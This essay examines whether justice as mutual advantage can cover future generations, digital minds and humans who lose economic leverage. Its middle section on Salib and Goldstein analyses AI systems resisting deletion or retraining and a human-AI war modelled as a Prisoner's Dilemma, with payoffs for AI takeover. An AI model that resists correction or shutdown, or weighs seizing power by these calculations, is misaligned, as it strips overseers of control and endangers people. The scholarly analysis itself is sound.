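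Gosseries argues that none of the three models handles changes in population well. Suppose 100 parents inherit 1,000 units and pass on 1,000 to 200 children. They have returned everything they received, but each child gets 5 units where each parent got 10. In the ascending model, small generations suffer instead. If 100 workers each pay 10 units to support 100 retired people, and only 50 workers follow them, each of the 50 must pay 20. They might do better to stop paying and save for themselves. Bognár (2024), in *Intergenerational Cooperation and Justice between Age Groups*, uses a simple model of indirect reciprocity to show how such cooperation can break down.

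### Heath's repeated game

Heath's account of cooperation between generations does not rely on gratitude or fairness. In *Intergenerational and intragenerational cooperation* (2025), he recalls answering some critics of Rawls who thought that generations could not cooperate because later ones cannot reciprocate. He replied that a version of the folk theorem covers players whose lives overlap, and that the people who reward or punish someone need not be the people she has helped or harmed.

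His main example is retirement. Many people in rich countries give up about 20% of their earnings while they work, and expect to live for about 18 years in retirement. That is possible only because younger people will produce what retirees consume. The young could break the arrangement, for instance by letting inflation wipe out the savings of the old, but they too will grow old and depend on younger people.

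Arrhenius turned Heath's argument into a simple game with four people alive at any time. A smaller version has one young, one middle-aged and one old person. Each person gets 2 units for every person cooperating, including herself if she cooperates. Anyone who doesn't cooperate gets an extra 3 units. Everyone cooperates until old age, when they have no future cooperation left to lose. If anyone younger stops cooperating, nobody ever cooperates again.

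| One person's life | Young | Middle-aged | Old | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone follows the rule | 4 | 4 | 7 | 15 |
| She stops cooperating when young | 5 | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Nobody ever cooperates | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 |

The game is an answer to Sauvé's objection because people in it cooperate for the sake of what will happen later in their own lives. They don't need anyone before them to have cooperated.

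Heath argued that the benefits of cooperation also give people a selfish reason not to ruin things for later generations. Suppose a fertiliser would increase the present harvest but permanently destroy the soil several generations from now. In the last period before the soil fails, nobody will have any future cooperation to lose, so nobody will cooperate. People in the period before that will foresee this, so they will have nothing to lose either. The same reasoning applies to each earlier period, back to the people deciding whether to use the fertiliser. If they used it, they would lose the benefits of cooperation in their own lifetimes. Heath concluded that every generation has an effective threat against all the earlier ones. He added that Parfit's non-identity problem does not arise, because this reason does not depend on anyone's obligations to later people.

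He thought this unravelling was happening in Canada in the 1990s. Baby boomers had paid so little into the public pension plan that younger people would have had to pay far more. Some boomers expected the young to refuse, so they wanted to leave the plan themselves.

The argument also implies that if people know which generation will be the last, cooperation unravels from that generation back to the present, even if nobody has damaged anything. Heath answers that it need not unravel if people are uncertain when the end will come. In the three-person game, the young still do better to cooperate as long as each period has more than about a 39% chance of being followed by another.

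### How to deplete without being punished

Arrhenius doubts that people would reason backwards in this way. They would have to be highly rational and confident that everyone after them would be too. If the soil were going to fail in a thousand years, they would have to reason back through 50 periods of 20 years. He compares this with a well-known puzzle in which a teacher promises a surprise exam next week. The pupils work out that it can't be on Friday, since by then they would expect it. They then rule out Thursday and each earlier day in the same way, so the exam surprises them when it comes.

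Even if the reasoning works, Arrhenius shows that it allows much depletion. Suppose the fertiliser ruins the soil for one period only. Someone who is young just before the ruined period gets 2 units for cooperating, then 3 in the ruined period and 7 in old age, or 12 in total. If she refused to cooperate, she would get 3 in each period, or 9 in total. So she cooperates, the scheme of cooperation survives, and the people who used the fertiliser go unpunished. Their successors could use it again after the soil recovered.

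If the soil stayed useless for two periods, she would have no reason to cooperate, and the threat would work. In general, Arrhenius finds that people can get away with damage that lasts at most two fewer generations than are alive at one time. If people live for 80 years and a generation is 20 years, four generations are alive at once and the damage can last 40 years. If a generation is 10 years, eight are alive and it can last 60. Whether the theory forbids a policy therefore depends on how we divide people into generations, and Arrhenius asks how we could do that without being arbitrary.

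Permanent damage can also go unpunished if it leaves later people with some reason to cooperate. In Arrhenius's game, each person gets 3 units when nobody cooperates. An earlier generation could reduce what cooperation yields to barely more than 3, and later people would still do better to cooperate. It could also destroy the fish and game that people would live on without cooperation, so that later people got 0 by refusing and 1 by cooperating, and had to cooperate to survive. This would worsen later people's disagreement point, as A could by threatening B, but without a threat.

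Heath answers that later generations need not accept every policy that leaves them some gain. They could refuse unfair ones, as Gauthier's narrowly compliant people do, and an imagined bargain between generations could settle what counts as fair. Arrhenius replies that refusal would be irrational, because later people would only make themselves worse off. He also asks why the theory should appeal to self-interest at all if the imagined bargain makes the terms fair. He concludes that intergenerational justice "remains an embarrassment for contractarians".

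That verdict seems right about fair shares, but Heath's argument does show that self-interested people can keep up an arrangement, such as a pension scheme, that lasts much longer than any of them. It also shows that they have some reason to avoid ruin that is permanent, foreseeable and near enough to reason about. But they could act on that reason and still leave later generations far less than they had themselves.

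### Why this is harder than a Prisoner's Dilemma

In a Prisoner's Dilemma, both parties would welcome an enforceable agreement. In *A Contract on Future Generations?*, Gardiner argues that generations face a more severe problem. Suppose that generations don't overlap, and that each can gain 5 units by polluting but makes the next lose 8.

| | Grandparents | Parents | Children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every generation pollutes | 5 | −3 | −3 |
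| No generation pollutes | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The parents and children would gain from an agreement that nobody pollutes, but the grandparents would lose from it. The grandparents have already polluted by the time the parents choose. The parents would get −8 if they didn't pollute and −3 if they did, so they have the same reason to pollute as the grandparents had.

Gosseries and Meyer report that, for Gardiner, the obstacles to cooperation are contingent in a standard Prisoner's Dilemma but not between generations. Two prisoners might cooperate if they could talk or if somebody could punish the one who cheats. Better communication would not help a generation of parents, because they cannot change what the grandparents have done.

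The example leaves out overlap between generations, which in practice lets the young put some pressure on the old. It is therefore a poor model of pensions and a better one of pollution whose worst effects come after a century. Gardiner thinks the attempts so far to link generations in a chain are inadequate, and that either contract theory needs rethinking or philosophers need a new kind of contract designed for generations. The parties to a contract that included all generations could meet only in imagination, and someone would have to decide whether the earliest could use the advantage of moving first. Taking that advantage away would be an impartial condition, not a result of bargaining.

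### Dividing space once for everyone

Suppose A and B's generation divides 100 units of space resources, 65 to A and 35 to B, and intends the division to last. Heath's argument works for a cornfield because the land yields its full harvest only if each new generation agrees to work it. After a single division of territory, later people have less cooperation to withhold. If the owners can hold what they have claimed without anyone's help, people born after the division can refuse their consent without depriving the owners of anything they value.

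How much later people get depends on whether they can reopen the division. If they can, Weikard's example suggests that A and B will use as much as possible before that happens. A and B couldn't use up a galaxy in one lifetime, so a great deal would remain. If later people can't reopen the division, they get only what the owners choose to leave or trade. Those who inherit from A or B may be very rich, while everyone else has to accept whatever terms the heirs offer.

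Gauthier's chain might secure something for the next generation if A and B will need its care. But people with such large holdings could probably offer very little and still find someone willing to look after them. If those without a share could get 3 units alone, an offer of 3.1 would be enough. Heath's threat does not help either, since later people would still have good reason to keep cooperating under an unequal settlement.

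The descending model of reciprocity also requires oddly little of A and B, who would owe their successors only as much as they received. They would have inherited the science that took them into space, but no galaxies. They could therefore keep or use up everything they were the first to claim, as long as they passed on an inheritance worth as much as their own.

### What impartial theories still have to explain

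Impartial theories do not need a chain, because if a person's weakness is no reason to give her less, neither is her date of birth. But they do need an account of claims that fits people who do not exist yet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts two theories of rights. On the will theory, someone has a right against another person only if she can demand or waive what he owes her, which people born after our deaths could never do. On the interest theory, the right only has to protect her interests, so our actions now can violate rights that people will have later. An impartial theorist who wants later people to have rights against us needs the interest theory or something like it.

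Some theories that reject bargaining power still base justice on shared institutions or practices. Reglitz, in *The Practice Independence of Intergenerational Justice*, argues that these theories can't account for some, if not all, duties to later generations, because the practices do not exist between people so far apart in time. Gentile and Sacconi (2026), in *Justice Across Generations*, describe Christie Hartley's attempt to avoid this problem by arguing that citizens owe it to one another to maintain a community of free and equal people, which requires them to protect those who will inherit it. But if present citizens owe this duty to one another, they could all agree to give the project up, and it is unclear what later people could then claim. Meijers notes that even theories based on common humanity have to deal with the non-identity problem.

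An impartial theory must also specify how much the living may use. Gosseries and Meyer compare the task to dividing a cake without knowing how many guests will come. If 100 units are divided equally, each generation gets 10 if there are ten generations and 0.1 if there are a thousand. If the number of generations has no limit, any equal share above zero is too large, so nobody may use anything. Rawls's just savings principle avoids that result because it does not require equal shares of a fixed stock, but it does not determine how much of a galaxy the first people to reach it may keep.

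## Digital minds and humans who lose their economic leverage

A hen will never be able to bargain with a farmer, but AI could give some parties leverage and take it from others. An AI system that now does whatever its owner tells it might become able to refuse, trade or fight. Most people might lose leverage because employers and governments no longer need their work.

### A game between humans and capable AIs

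Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, consider AI systems that have different goals from ours, can plan ahead, and might win a fight with humanity but can't be sure of it. The law now treats such a system as property, so its owner may copy, alter or delete it, with the support of courts and police. An owner whose system shares 40% of their goals has a reason to replace it with one that shares 80%. The system has a reason to resist, because it can't pursue its goals once it is gone.

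Salib, a legal scholar, and Goldstein, a philosopher, describe this as a game in which each side either attacks the other, by trying to disempower it permanently, or leaves it alone.

| | Humans attack | Humans leave AIs alone |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | AIs 1,000, humans 1,000 | AIs 5,000, humans 0 |
| AIs leave humans alone | AIs 0, humans 5,000 | AIs 3,000, humans 3,000 |

This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, like the one A and B faced over keeping their agreement, so both sides attack even though both would prefer peace. Threatening AIs with punishment would not help, because they already expect deletion.

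A right not to be deleted might help. Suppose humans still make AIs work for them but treat them well enough that AIs get 1,500 and humans get 3,500. The AIs would then obey, because fighting back would bring them only 1,000. But AIs must get more than 1,000 and humans more than the 3,000 they would have by leaving AIs alone, so no division would satisfy both unless a one-sided attack were worth more than 4,000. Salib and Goldstein also doubt that AIs would trust such a right, because humans would lose whatever AIs gained by it, and humans who expected AIs to grow stronger would have a reason to strike before that happened.

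### Why trade might keep the peace

Salib and Goldstein would instead let AIs make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them, as corporations already can. A contract between humans and AIs not to destroy each other would be worthless, because no court would survive to enforce it. But courts could enforce small deals, such as a vaccine design in return for computing time. In their model, each deal is worth 3 to each side, so after 1,667 deals each side has more than the 5,000 it would gain from a successful attack.

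That calculation values a deal in the distant future as highly as one today. Salib and Goldstein write that discounting would generally just raise the number of deals needed, but this is true only if the discount is very small. If each deal is worth 1% less than the one before, an endless series is worth 300. Trade is worth more than a successful attack only if the discount is below 0.06% per deal. For parties who trade once a day, that is about 20% a year, so the argument is plausible if they trade often or each deal is large.

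An attacker could presumably also keep what it had already earned, so only future trade gives it a reason not to attack. If AIs expect to stop needing humans by a certain date, cooperation could unravel backwards from that date, as in Heath's example of the ruined soil. Salib and Goldstein accept that their argument fails once humans have nothing to offer.

Even when both sides would gain more from trade than from war, each will attack if it expects the other to. Salib and Goldstein think granting AIs rights would help by signalling that humans intend to cooperate. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) starts from a similar game, with one peaceful and one violent equilibrium. Only the violent one remains if the AI expects to gain at least as much from fighting as from peace.

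An agreement that avoids war can still give the two sides unequal shares. In another of Salib and Goldstein's examples, a war between humans and AIs would destroy 20 of 100 units, and the winner would take the remaining 80. If each side has an even chance of winning, each can expect 40 units from war, and the Nash solution gives each of them 50. If the AIs have a 90% chance of winning, they can expect 72 units and humans 8, and the Nash solution gives the AIs 82 and humans 18. Humans get much less in the second case because they are weaker. Salib and Goldstein write about human safety and do not claim that shares reached in this way are just.

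The fallbacks also depend on which rights AIs have. *Against Coercion* (2026) would give an AI inalienable ownership of its weights (the numbers that store what it has learned) and of the computers it needs. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) argues that the law could give AIs rights and still let people switch off a dangerous AI, by balancing rights against each other and following due process. An AI that owns its computers has more to fall back on than one that people may lawfully switch off.

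### AI rights and AI welfare

Salib and Goldstein find little safety reason to give rights to systems that people can easily control, because those systems pose little danger. A weak system that can suffer is therefore in C's position, with interests but no leverage.

*AI welfare vs. AI rights*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, distinguishes between protecting AIs from harm, as we do with children, and letting them run their own lives, as we do with adults. The author favours both but thinks advocates have neglected freedom. One commenter objects that economic rights would mostly help the most powerful AIs, which may not need much help. The commenter adds that weaker minds could be very numerous, and that a right not to be tortured matters more than a right to start a business. The author replies that capable minds may be numerous too, and that an AI that owns its hardware or chooses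 its operator can protect itself from abuse.

The author also argues that strong groups often trade with weaker ones instead of exploiting them. Large countries trade with small ones, and large companies hire low-paid workers. Salib and Goldstein cite similar evidence, including a finding that Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. But the weaker side in these cases has goods or labour to offer, so we can learn little from them about minds with nothing to withhold. Even having something to offer may not prevent exploitation. A critic of the post points out that American slaveholders could talk to the people they enslaved and make agreements with them, whereas people protect newborn babies, who can't negotiate.

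The post's author agrees that animals and small children need good treatment but not economic rights, and weak digital minds would presumably need the same. Salib and Goldstein prefer to avoid questions about consciousness because nobody knows how to settle them, whereas anyone can observe how an AI behaves. That is a good reason to base safety policy on behaviour, but a policy based only on behaviour overlooks a mind that suffers and can do nothing about it.

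### Minds whose makers choose what they want

Digital minds differ from the parties discussed so far because their makers can decide what they want, how many of them exist and what they get if they refuse a deal. Suppose a company, A, makes a digital mind, D. A can produce 40 units alone and 100 with D's help. The table shows how the Nash solution divides the 100 units, depending on how A sets up D.

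| What A has arranged | A's share | D's share |
|---|---|---|
| D could earn 10 units without A | 65 | 35 |
| D gets nothing if it refuses | 70 | 30 |
| D gets nothing if it refuses and has no use for more than 1 unit | 99 | 1 |
| D enjoys the work and has no use for any units | 100 | 0 |

In the last row, D agrees to work for nothing and prefers this to having no work. Both parties gain, which is all that justice as mutual advantage requires. But D consents because of preferences that A chose.

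A can also weaken D by copying it. Suppose D gets nothing if it refuses and has ordinary wants, but A makes a copy that could do the same job. The Shapley value gives A 80 units and D and its copy 10 each, so together they get less than the 30 that D got alone. The core gives A everything, because A can replace either one with the other. If the two acted together, they could demand 30 units. Salib and Goldstein think that copies with the same goals might well act as one, and they would not let AIs copy themselves freely. So digital minds may gain strength from copying if they control it, even though copying by their owner weakens them.

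Suppose A creates a digital mind, D, that wants only to please A. Gauthier could disregard this wish, since his bargainers ignore one another's interests. But D's lack of other wants would still count against D in the bargain, even if A caused it. Gauthier's proviso does not clearly help D either, because it compares D's situation with what D could expect in A's absence, and D would not exist without A.

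Binmore's and Harsanyi's choosers would imagine being D with D's own tastes, so they would not think D lacked anything. Rawls uses a list of primary goods, so D's small wants would not reduce its claim. But a maker could build D without the capacity for a sense of justice, which Rawls required.

For Scanlon, D's agreement does not settle the matter. If D suffers but its makers have built it never to object, it has a strong complaint that it cannot voice. The case is harder if D really is content. It then has little reason to want more units, and if it complains about its design, A can answer that a different design would have produced a different mind. Scanlon could reply by appealing to generic reasons, since anyone whose maker can shape their wants has reason to want limits on that power, whatever they end up wanting. Barry could add that if A decided D's answer in advance, the answer gives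 A no evidence that the terms are fair.

A digital mind's consent to an arrangement is weak evidence that the arrangement is fair when the maker who profits from it also designed the mind. People who want to divide resources by consent would therefore first need rules about what makers may design. Parents also shape their children's wants, and a mind that enjoys its work is better off than one that hates it. These are reasons against a general ban on making contented minds, but they do not show that the maker deserves everything those minds produce.

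### What people can offer when nobody needs their work

Humans could lose their economic leverage even if no one redesigns them. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies and governments serve people fairly well because people vote and choose what to buy, and because neither system could function without human work. In the United States, pay for labour has stayed at about 60% of national output for over a century, and consumer spending is about 70%. If AI could do the work better and more cheaply, companies that kept human staff would lose business to those that did not, and most people would lose the income they now spend. Unions would lose bargaining power. A state funded by taxes on AI profits would have little reason to represent its citizens. If machines could also do the fighting, governments would no longer depend on soldiers who might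 refuse an order to fire on a crowd.

Kulveit and colleagues think that ordinary competition would be enough to cause this, even without an AI that seeks power, and that losses in one area would cause losses in others. Companies that gained from automation could, for example, spend some of the money to change laws and public opinion.

In the original example, let A stand for the owners of capital and B for everyone else. A could produce 40 units alone and B 10, but together they produced 100, so B got 35. If AI lets A produce 100 units alone, B adds only the 10 it can produce by itself, so there is no surplus to share and B gets 10. If A also outbids B for land and energy, B may not be able to produce even that. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish absolute disempowerment, in which people struggle to meet basic needs in a rich economy, from relative disempowerment, in which people remain well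 off but control a shrinking share of resources.

*Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing AI, compares humans' loss of economic leverage with the situation in states funded by oil instead of their citizens' labour, such as Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman. It claims that most citizens of these states live in abject poverty, which is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman. Rulers there have shared much of the oil income but given citizens little say in government. People who lose their economic leverage might therefore lose their political voice without becoming poor, at least while generosity costs the strong very little.

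Rights for AIs might speed up this loss. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a scenario in which robots become legal persons in 2030 and soon do nearly all valuable work. Humans become a minority of consumers and then of voters. So the rights that Salib and Goldstein recommend to prevent a war could weaken humans in peacetime, although war might be worse.

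On a mutual-advantage theory, B's loss need not be unjust, because owners have no reason to pay for work they don't want. Binmore would expect ideas of fairness to adjust to the new balance of power, though old habits might protect B for a while. For Barry and Scanlon, B's claims remain the same because those claims never depended on B's usefulness.

### Comparative advantage, capital and votes

Salib and Goldstein think human work could stay valuable even if AIs did every job better. In their example, a tax lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour could prepare her own tax return in half an hour, but she saves money by paying an accountant $300 to do it. The accountant has a comparative advantage because her time is worth less in other uses. Similarly, an AI that is short of computer chips might pay people to maintain its machines so that it could use its chips for something it values more.

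Comparative advantage does not guarantee a living wage, however. Suppose a person needs 10 units of energy a day to survive and does a job that an AI could do using 6 units. The AI will offer no more than 6. If doing the job itself would instead occupy chips that could earn the AI 50 units, it might offer up to 50. Salib and Goldstein accept that the outcome depends on what AIs lack. If AIs were short of energy, they would do better to seize it and let people starve.

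People also own capital. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of critical notes, argues that if AIs earn no wages, all income will go to these human owners. If AIs do earn wages, competition from newly made AIs may drive wages down to the cost of running an AI, and governments could tax whatever remained. The leaders of the main states and AI companies are also few enough to coordinate if they see that they are losing power. The author guesses that, if AI does what people intend, all humans losing power is about ten times less likely than power becoming extremely concentrated in a few people.

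This is a strong objection to the claim that all of humanity would lose control. But it does not help most people, because only a few own enough capital to replace their wages. B can no longer insist on a share, whether B's leverage passes to machines or to a small group of owners.

People could still vote to redistribute income. But Salib and Goldstein's doubts about a right not to be deleted apply here too. A basic income for people whose work nobody needs is a transfer, so those who pay for it would gain by ending it. Even if they promised to fund it while workers still had leverage, they might stop once that leverage was gone. *Position* sensibly recommends taxing AI before governments lose their incentive to do so, but a government without that incentive could also repeal the tax. Small shareholders face a similar risk, because their shares are worth something only while the powerful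 respect property rights.

### How people could tell that they were losing leverage

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also predicts that a gradual loss would leave people time to respond. That depends on whether they notice the loss, and Kulveit and colleagues warn that rapid growth could hide it. A lasting fall in labour's share of output to well below 60% would be evidence of lost leverage but not proof, because people might own enough capital to make up the difference. The amount of capital a typical household owned would therefore matter, as well as the population's total.

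More direct evidence of lost leverage would come from what happens when people withhold their work. Strikes might no longer stop production, and employers might no longer raise pay to keep staff who threaten to leave. Governments might come to rely less on taxes from wages, and more often ignore voters who disagree with the owners of AI. A fall in training could be an early sign, since Kulveit and colleagues expect companies and workers to stop investing in skills they think AI will soon replace.

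*Who's in Charge?* (2026) looks for patterns of disempowerment in people's actual use of AI models. It suggests that people who rely on AI may produce work that no longer reflects their own values, and that this could matter economically if they outcompete people who work without it. But these concerns are more about people's judgment and values than their bargaining power, and people who think entirely for themselves can still lack bargaining power if they have nothing that employers need.

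The forecasts could also be wrong about the technology. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that the gradual scenarios it examines all assume uninterrupted technical progress. If progress stopped while many jobs still needed people, workers would keep much of their leverage. If AI took over most of today's tasks and strikes still worked, that would be good evidence for Salib and Goldstein's view that human work can stay valuable for a long time.

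## Protection through the sympathies of the powerful

Hens and weak digital minds have no leverage, but some of the people who care about them do. A defender of mutual advantage can therefore say that C doesn't need a place in the bargain as long as someone in it wants C to be safe. Gauthier allows bargainers to want anything, so B might want C to be safe.

### Buying protection

In a moral trade, parties with different values make an exchange that each regards as an improvement. In one of Forethought's examples, someone buys a caged bird to set it free. In another, Annie cares about recycling and Bob hates litter, so Bob starts recycling and Annie stops littering in return.

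Suppose A has 65 units and B has 35, and the most profitable use of A's share would harm C. A would lose 2 units by using its share harmlessly, and B would give up as much as 5 to keep C safe. Any transfer from B to A of between 2 and 5 units leaves both better off. The Nash solution sets the transfer at 3.5, so A ends up with 66.5 units, and B ends up with 31.5 units and C's safety, which it values at 5. But if A would lose 8 units by using its share harmlessly, B wouldn't give up enough to make up for the loss, and A would harm C.

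C's own loss does not enter into this calculation. The trade depends only on A's costs and B's feelings, whether C would die or suffer only a scratch. B also pays for something that A may already owe C. If C has a claim not to be harmed, A should bear the cost of 2 units itself, and B should keep its 3.5 units.

Trade could still prevent a great deal of harm. Forethought argues that even if most people cared little about digital minds, a minority who did care could greatly improve those minds' welfare, if doing so required little sacrifice from everyone else. Tomasik (2013) had earlier described such a deal in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*. Several groups want to run useful programs that happen to contain suffering. People who want to prevent suffering give them stars and planets, and in return the groups use programs that need slightly more resources but contain no suffering. In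 another example, a company trains robots with an effective but painful method. Campaigners want a ban, and the legislature compromises by allowing the method only when the company can show an ethics committee a clear need.

In these cases the harm is a side effect that the other party can avoid while giving up little. Trade achieves much less when both sides want to use every available resource for their own aims, because few uses of a galaxy come close to the best for both. Some people also refuse to trade over values they hold sacred. Tomasik notes that offers of money can make them less willing to compromise, though they may accept a concession on another sacred value.

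### How protection varies with power

Tomasik's main example has two groups competing to control the future. Deep ecologists want to preserve wild ecosystems as they are, and animal welfarists want to end the suffering in them, even if that means removing most wildlife. Each side values complete victory at 100 and defeat at 0. If they are equally likely to win, each can expect 50 from a fight. But the welfarists could leave the large animals that ecologists love most and remove mainly insects, or replace some animals with robots that suffer less. Tomasik suggests such a compromise might be worth 60 to each side.

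He also gives a formula for the best compromises available. If the welfarists get w, the ecologists get 100 − w²/100. The table shows the Nash solution for this formula, with each side's expected result from a fight as its fallback.

| Welfarists' chance of winning a fight | Value of the compromise to welfarists | Value to ecologists |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60.8 | 63.1 |
| 20% | 33.3 | 88.9 |
| 5% | 14.7 | 97.8 |
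| 0% | 0 | 100 |

Bargaining helps sympathisers even when they have little power. If the welfarists have a 5% chance of winning a fight, they get nearly three times as much from bargaining as they could expect from fighting, because the ecologists give up what they value least. But as the welfarists lose power, the animals lose most of their protection, although they suffer as much as before. Tomasik accepts that compromises give more to the powerful and sees "no way around it".

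If only a few people hold power, perhaps none of them will be sympathetic. Suppose one person in 100 cares enough about digital minds to pay for their protection, and the people in power resemble the general population. If 1,000 people hold power, at least one of them will almost certainly care, but the chance falls to about 10% if only ten do. Forethought lists concentration of power among the main obstacles to a good future through trade because a small group is less likely to include people with the right moral views.

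Sympathisers must also be able to check whether the others keep their word, because C can't report a breach. Tomasik points out that a message from the edge of our supercluster of galaxies would take 55 million years to reach the centre. He suggests mixing the groups within each galaxy, so that each group can watch the others locally.

### When many people care a little

Suppose that using A's share harmlessly costs 8 units, and that ten people each value C's protection at 1. Together they value it at 10, so they would all gain if each paid 0.8. But nobody will pay 8 units alone for something worth 1 to him. If the other nine are going to cover the full cost, the tenth does better to keep his money, because C will be safe anyway. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* distinguishes these two results, one in which nobody produces the good and one in which some people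 produce it while others benefit without contributing.

C's safety would count as a moral public good, which Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) defines as something that many people want to exist for moral reasons. The economist Milton Friedman described the problem with such goods in 1962. He was distressed by the sight of poverty and benefited from its relief, but benefited just as much if someone else paid for it.

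The gains from solving this problem grow with the number of people. Forethought imagines a million people who each own a galaxy. Each values a unit of resources spent on simulated copies of himself 1,000 times as much as a unit spent on happy civilisations, and cares nothing for other people's copies. Acting alone, they all make copies of themselves. If they all agreed to build happy civilisations instead, each would lose 1,000 units of value for every unit of resources he gave up, but gain 1,000,000 from everyone's contributions. So even very selfish people could have reason to spend everything on a shared good. The same reasoning would apply to protecting powerless parties if nearly everyone cared about them slightly.

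A government can solve the free-rider problem by taxing everyone 0.8 units, but only if enough voters care about protecting C. If four of the ten people valued C's protection at 2.5 units each and the rest didn't care, its total value to the group would still be 10, but six voters would have no reason to approve the tax.

Voluntary agreements would let the four pay without the other six, but they are hard to design. Under an assurance contract, for example, people who sign pay only if enough others sign too. Suppose each of the original ten is 90% likely to sign. A contract that needs all ten signatures succeeds only about 35% of the time. If it needs nine, and the signers share the cost equally, each person has a reason not to sign. About 39% of the time, the contract succeeds only because he signs, and he gains 0.11. Another 39% of the time, it would have succeeded without him, and signing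 costs him 0.8. Forethought considered several other schemes and found similar weaknesses.

Advanced technology could make the problem worse. People who expected to be asked to contribute to C's safety might alter their own minds so that they no longer cared about C, and leave its protection to others. If everyone did this, nobody would contribute, and C would lose even the sympathy it had.

Forethought also considers people who treat their own choice as evidence of what others who reason like them will do, including people too far away to contact. Such a person would expect the others to keep their money if he kept his, so he would have no incentive to free-ride on their contributions. This applies only to people who accept a disputed theory of rational choice.

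All these gains depend on people spending more on a cause when their money achieves more. Forethought notes that most people today instead give a roughly fixed share of their income and rarely increase it when they learn that a charity is very effective. Agreeing to contribute together would not raise the total that such people give.

Sharing power widely may not help C either. Suppose ten people have 10 units each, and each cares about C only after having 10 units for himself. They would spend nothing on C, but one such person with all 100 units would spend 90. An agreement among the ten would help only if each valued a unit spent on C at more than a tenth of a unit spent on himself. So C might do better under one mildly sympathetic ruler than among many mildly sympathetic equals, though a ruler who did not care at all would put it in much greater danger.

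### What people would want if they knew more

People might care more about powerless parties if they were better informed. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposed a goal for advanced AI that relies on this kind of improvement. According to Arbital's later account, *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a superintelligent AI would work out what existing humans would want if they knew what it knew, could consider every argument and understood themselves fully. It would then act on the wishes that most of them would share.

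The proposal counts all living humans equally, including small children and members of tribes who have never heard of AI. It counts animals, future people and digital minds only as far as those humans would care about them. One reason for leaving out animals is that we might be wrong to think they matter, and if they do matter, our better-informed selves will protect them anyway. Another is that nobody knows what a better-informed animal would want, and it might want to rule over other animals and make them suffer. Yudkowsky also thinks it fair for people who care about animals to use some of their own influence to protect them, since other people may care about other things.

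A minority could still prevail, because the proposal counts how strongly people want something. If protecting hens would make 95 people worse off by 1 unit each and the other five better off by 50 units each, protection would win by 250 to 95. Yudkowsky expects such cases to be common because he doubts that most people would gain much from hurting animals once a superintelligent AI provided for them.

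This is a reasonable answer if cruelty is only a cheap way of getting food, but a weaker one if people want something that itself involves suffering. A contribution to the online discussion *animal welfare concerns are dominated by post asi futures* suggests that some people might still want wild nature left as it is, or a farming life with live, unmodified animals.

Arbital discusses a worse case, in which 90% of people would, after full reflection, want to own artificial people as slaves. As a safeguard, it suggests letting those who contributed to building the AI accept or reject the result, judging by what they would want on reflection. If they reject it, the AI repeats the process without the parts of people's wishes that would, given unchecked power, disregard others. If the contributors reject that result too, the AI shuts down. This would help the artificial people if the contributors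 cared about them, but it would make their safety depend on whoever built the AI.

The proposal combines impartial reasons with reasons of mutual advantage. It includes powerless humans partly because ignoring them would be unkind, and partly because they will be present in the future and their relatives might object. Animals aren't supporting the project and can't get angry if it ignores them, but infants can't get angry about it either, and many animals will also be present in the future. A commenter on the Arbital page objects to giving everyone equal weight. The commenter argues that if the aim is to prevent conflict, the AI should give people enough influence to keep them from opposing it. Equal weights would greatly reduce the influence of researchers, investors and regulators, who could cause the most trouble.

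Moret, in *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning*, proposes counting every being that might be sentient, meaning able to have good or bad experiences. He asks us to imagine an AI that worked out only what men, or only the head of an AI company, would want. Women might do well under the men-only AI if men cared enough about them, but few people would accept that as a reason to leave women out. Moret argues that we shouldn't accept it for animals and digital minds either. He thinks leaving them out would be more dangerous, since humans have treated animals far worse than they would probably treat other humans after long reflection, and suffering digital minds may take few resources to copy.

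Counting minds that don't exist yet would create another danger, because an AI trying to satisfy everyone who would exist after it acted could create vast numbers of minds with simple wants and satisfy those wants. Moret would therefore count new minds only once they exist, and let existing beings decide whether to create them. This prevents the AI from choosing whom it has to satisfy, but a majority of existing beings could still create minds like themselves to outvote the rest.

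Moret's analogy is a strong objection to relying on human sympathy alone. Designers could respond by requiring the AI to give weight to a hen's welfare whatever people want, without making it guess what she would want if she understood physics. That would avoid the problem of strange animal wishes, but the designers would have to decide what is good for her and could get it wrong.

### Threats against people who care

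B's concern for C also gives A a new way to get resources from B. Suppose nothing A wants to do with its share would harm C, but A could harm C deliberately at a cost of 1 unit. If B believes A will do this unless B pays, the Nash solution has B pay 2 units. Each then gains 3 units compared with A carrying out the threat. But B has paid for safety that C would have had if A had never made the threat. If B valued C's safety at 20 instead of 5, it would pay 9.5. If B didn't care about C, A couldn't use C to threaten B, and C would be in no danger.

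In *Morals by Agreement*, Gauthier saw a related danger in ordinary life. Fellow-feeling enriches people's lives, he wrote, but becomes a source of exploitation when it leads them to accept arrangements they would otherwise find too burdensome. He credited feminist thought with making this clear. A mother who will look after a sick child whatever anyone else does may end up doing all the work. This is one reason Gauthier's bargainers ignore one another's interests.

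But his rule excludes only concern for the other bargainers. C isn't one of them, so B may bring C's safety into the bargain, just as someone else might bring in the protection of a forest, and A can take advantage of B's concern in the same way. If we extended the rule to B's concern for C, A couldn't exploit B, but C would get nothing from the bargain. B could help C only afterwards, out of its own share.

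Gauthier's proviso and his later account of threats would rule out A's threat to harm C. But a party that rejects the proviso might bind itself in advance to carry out its threats. Forethought hopes that advanced AI will make contracts unbreakable, and the same technology might make threats unbreakable.

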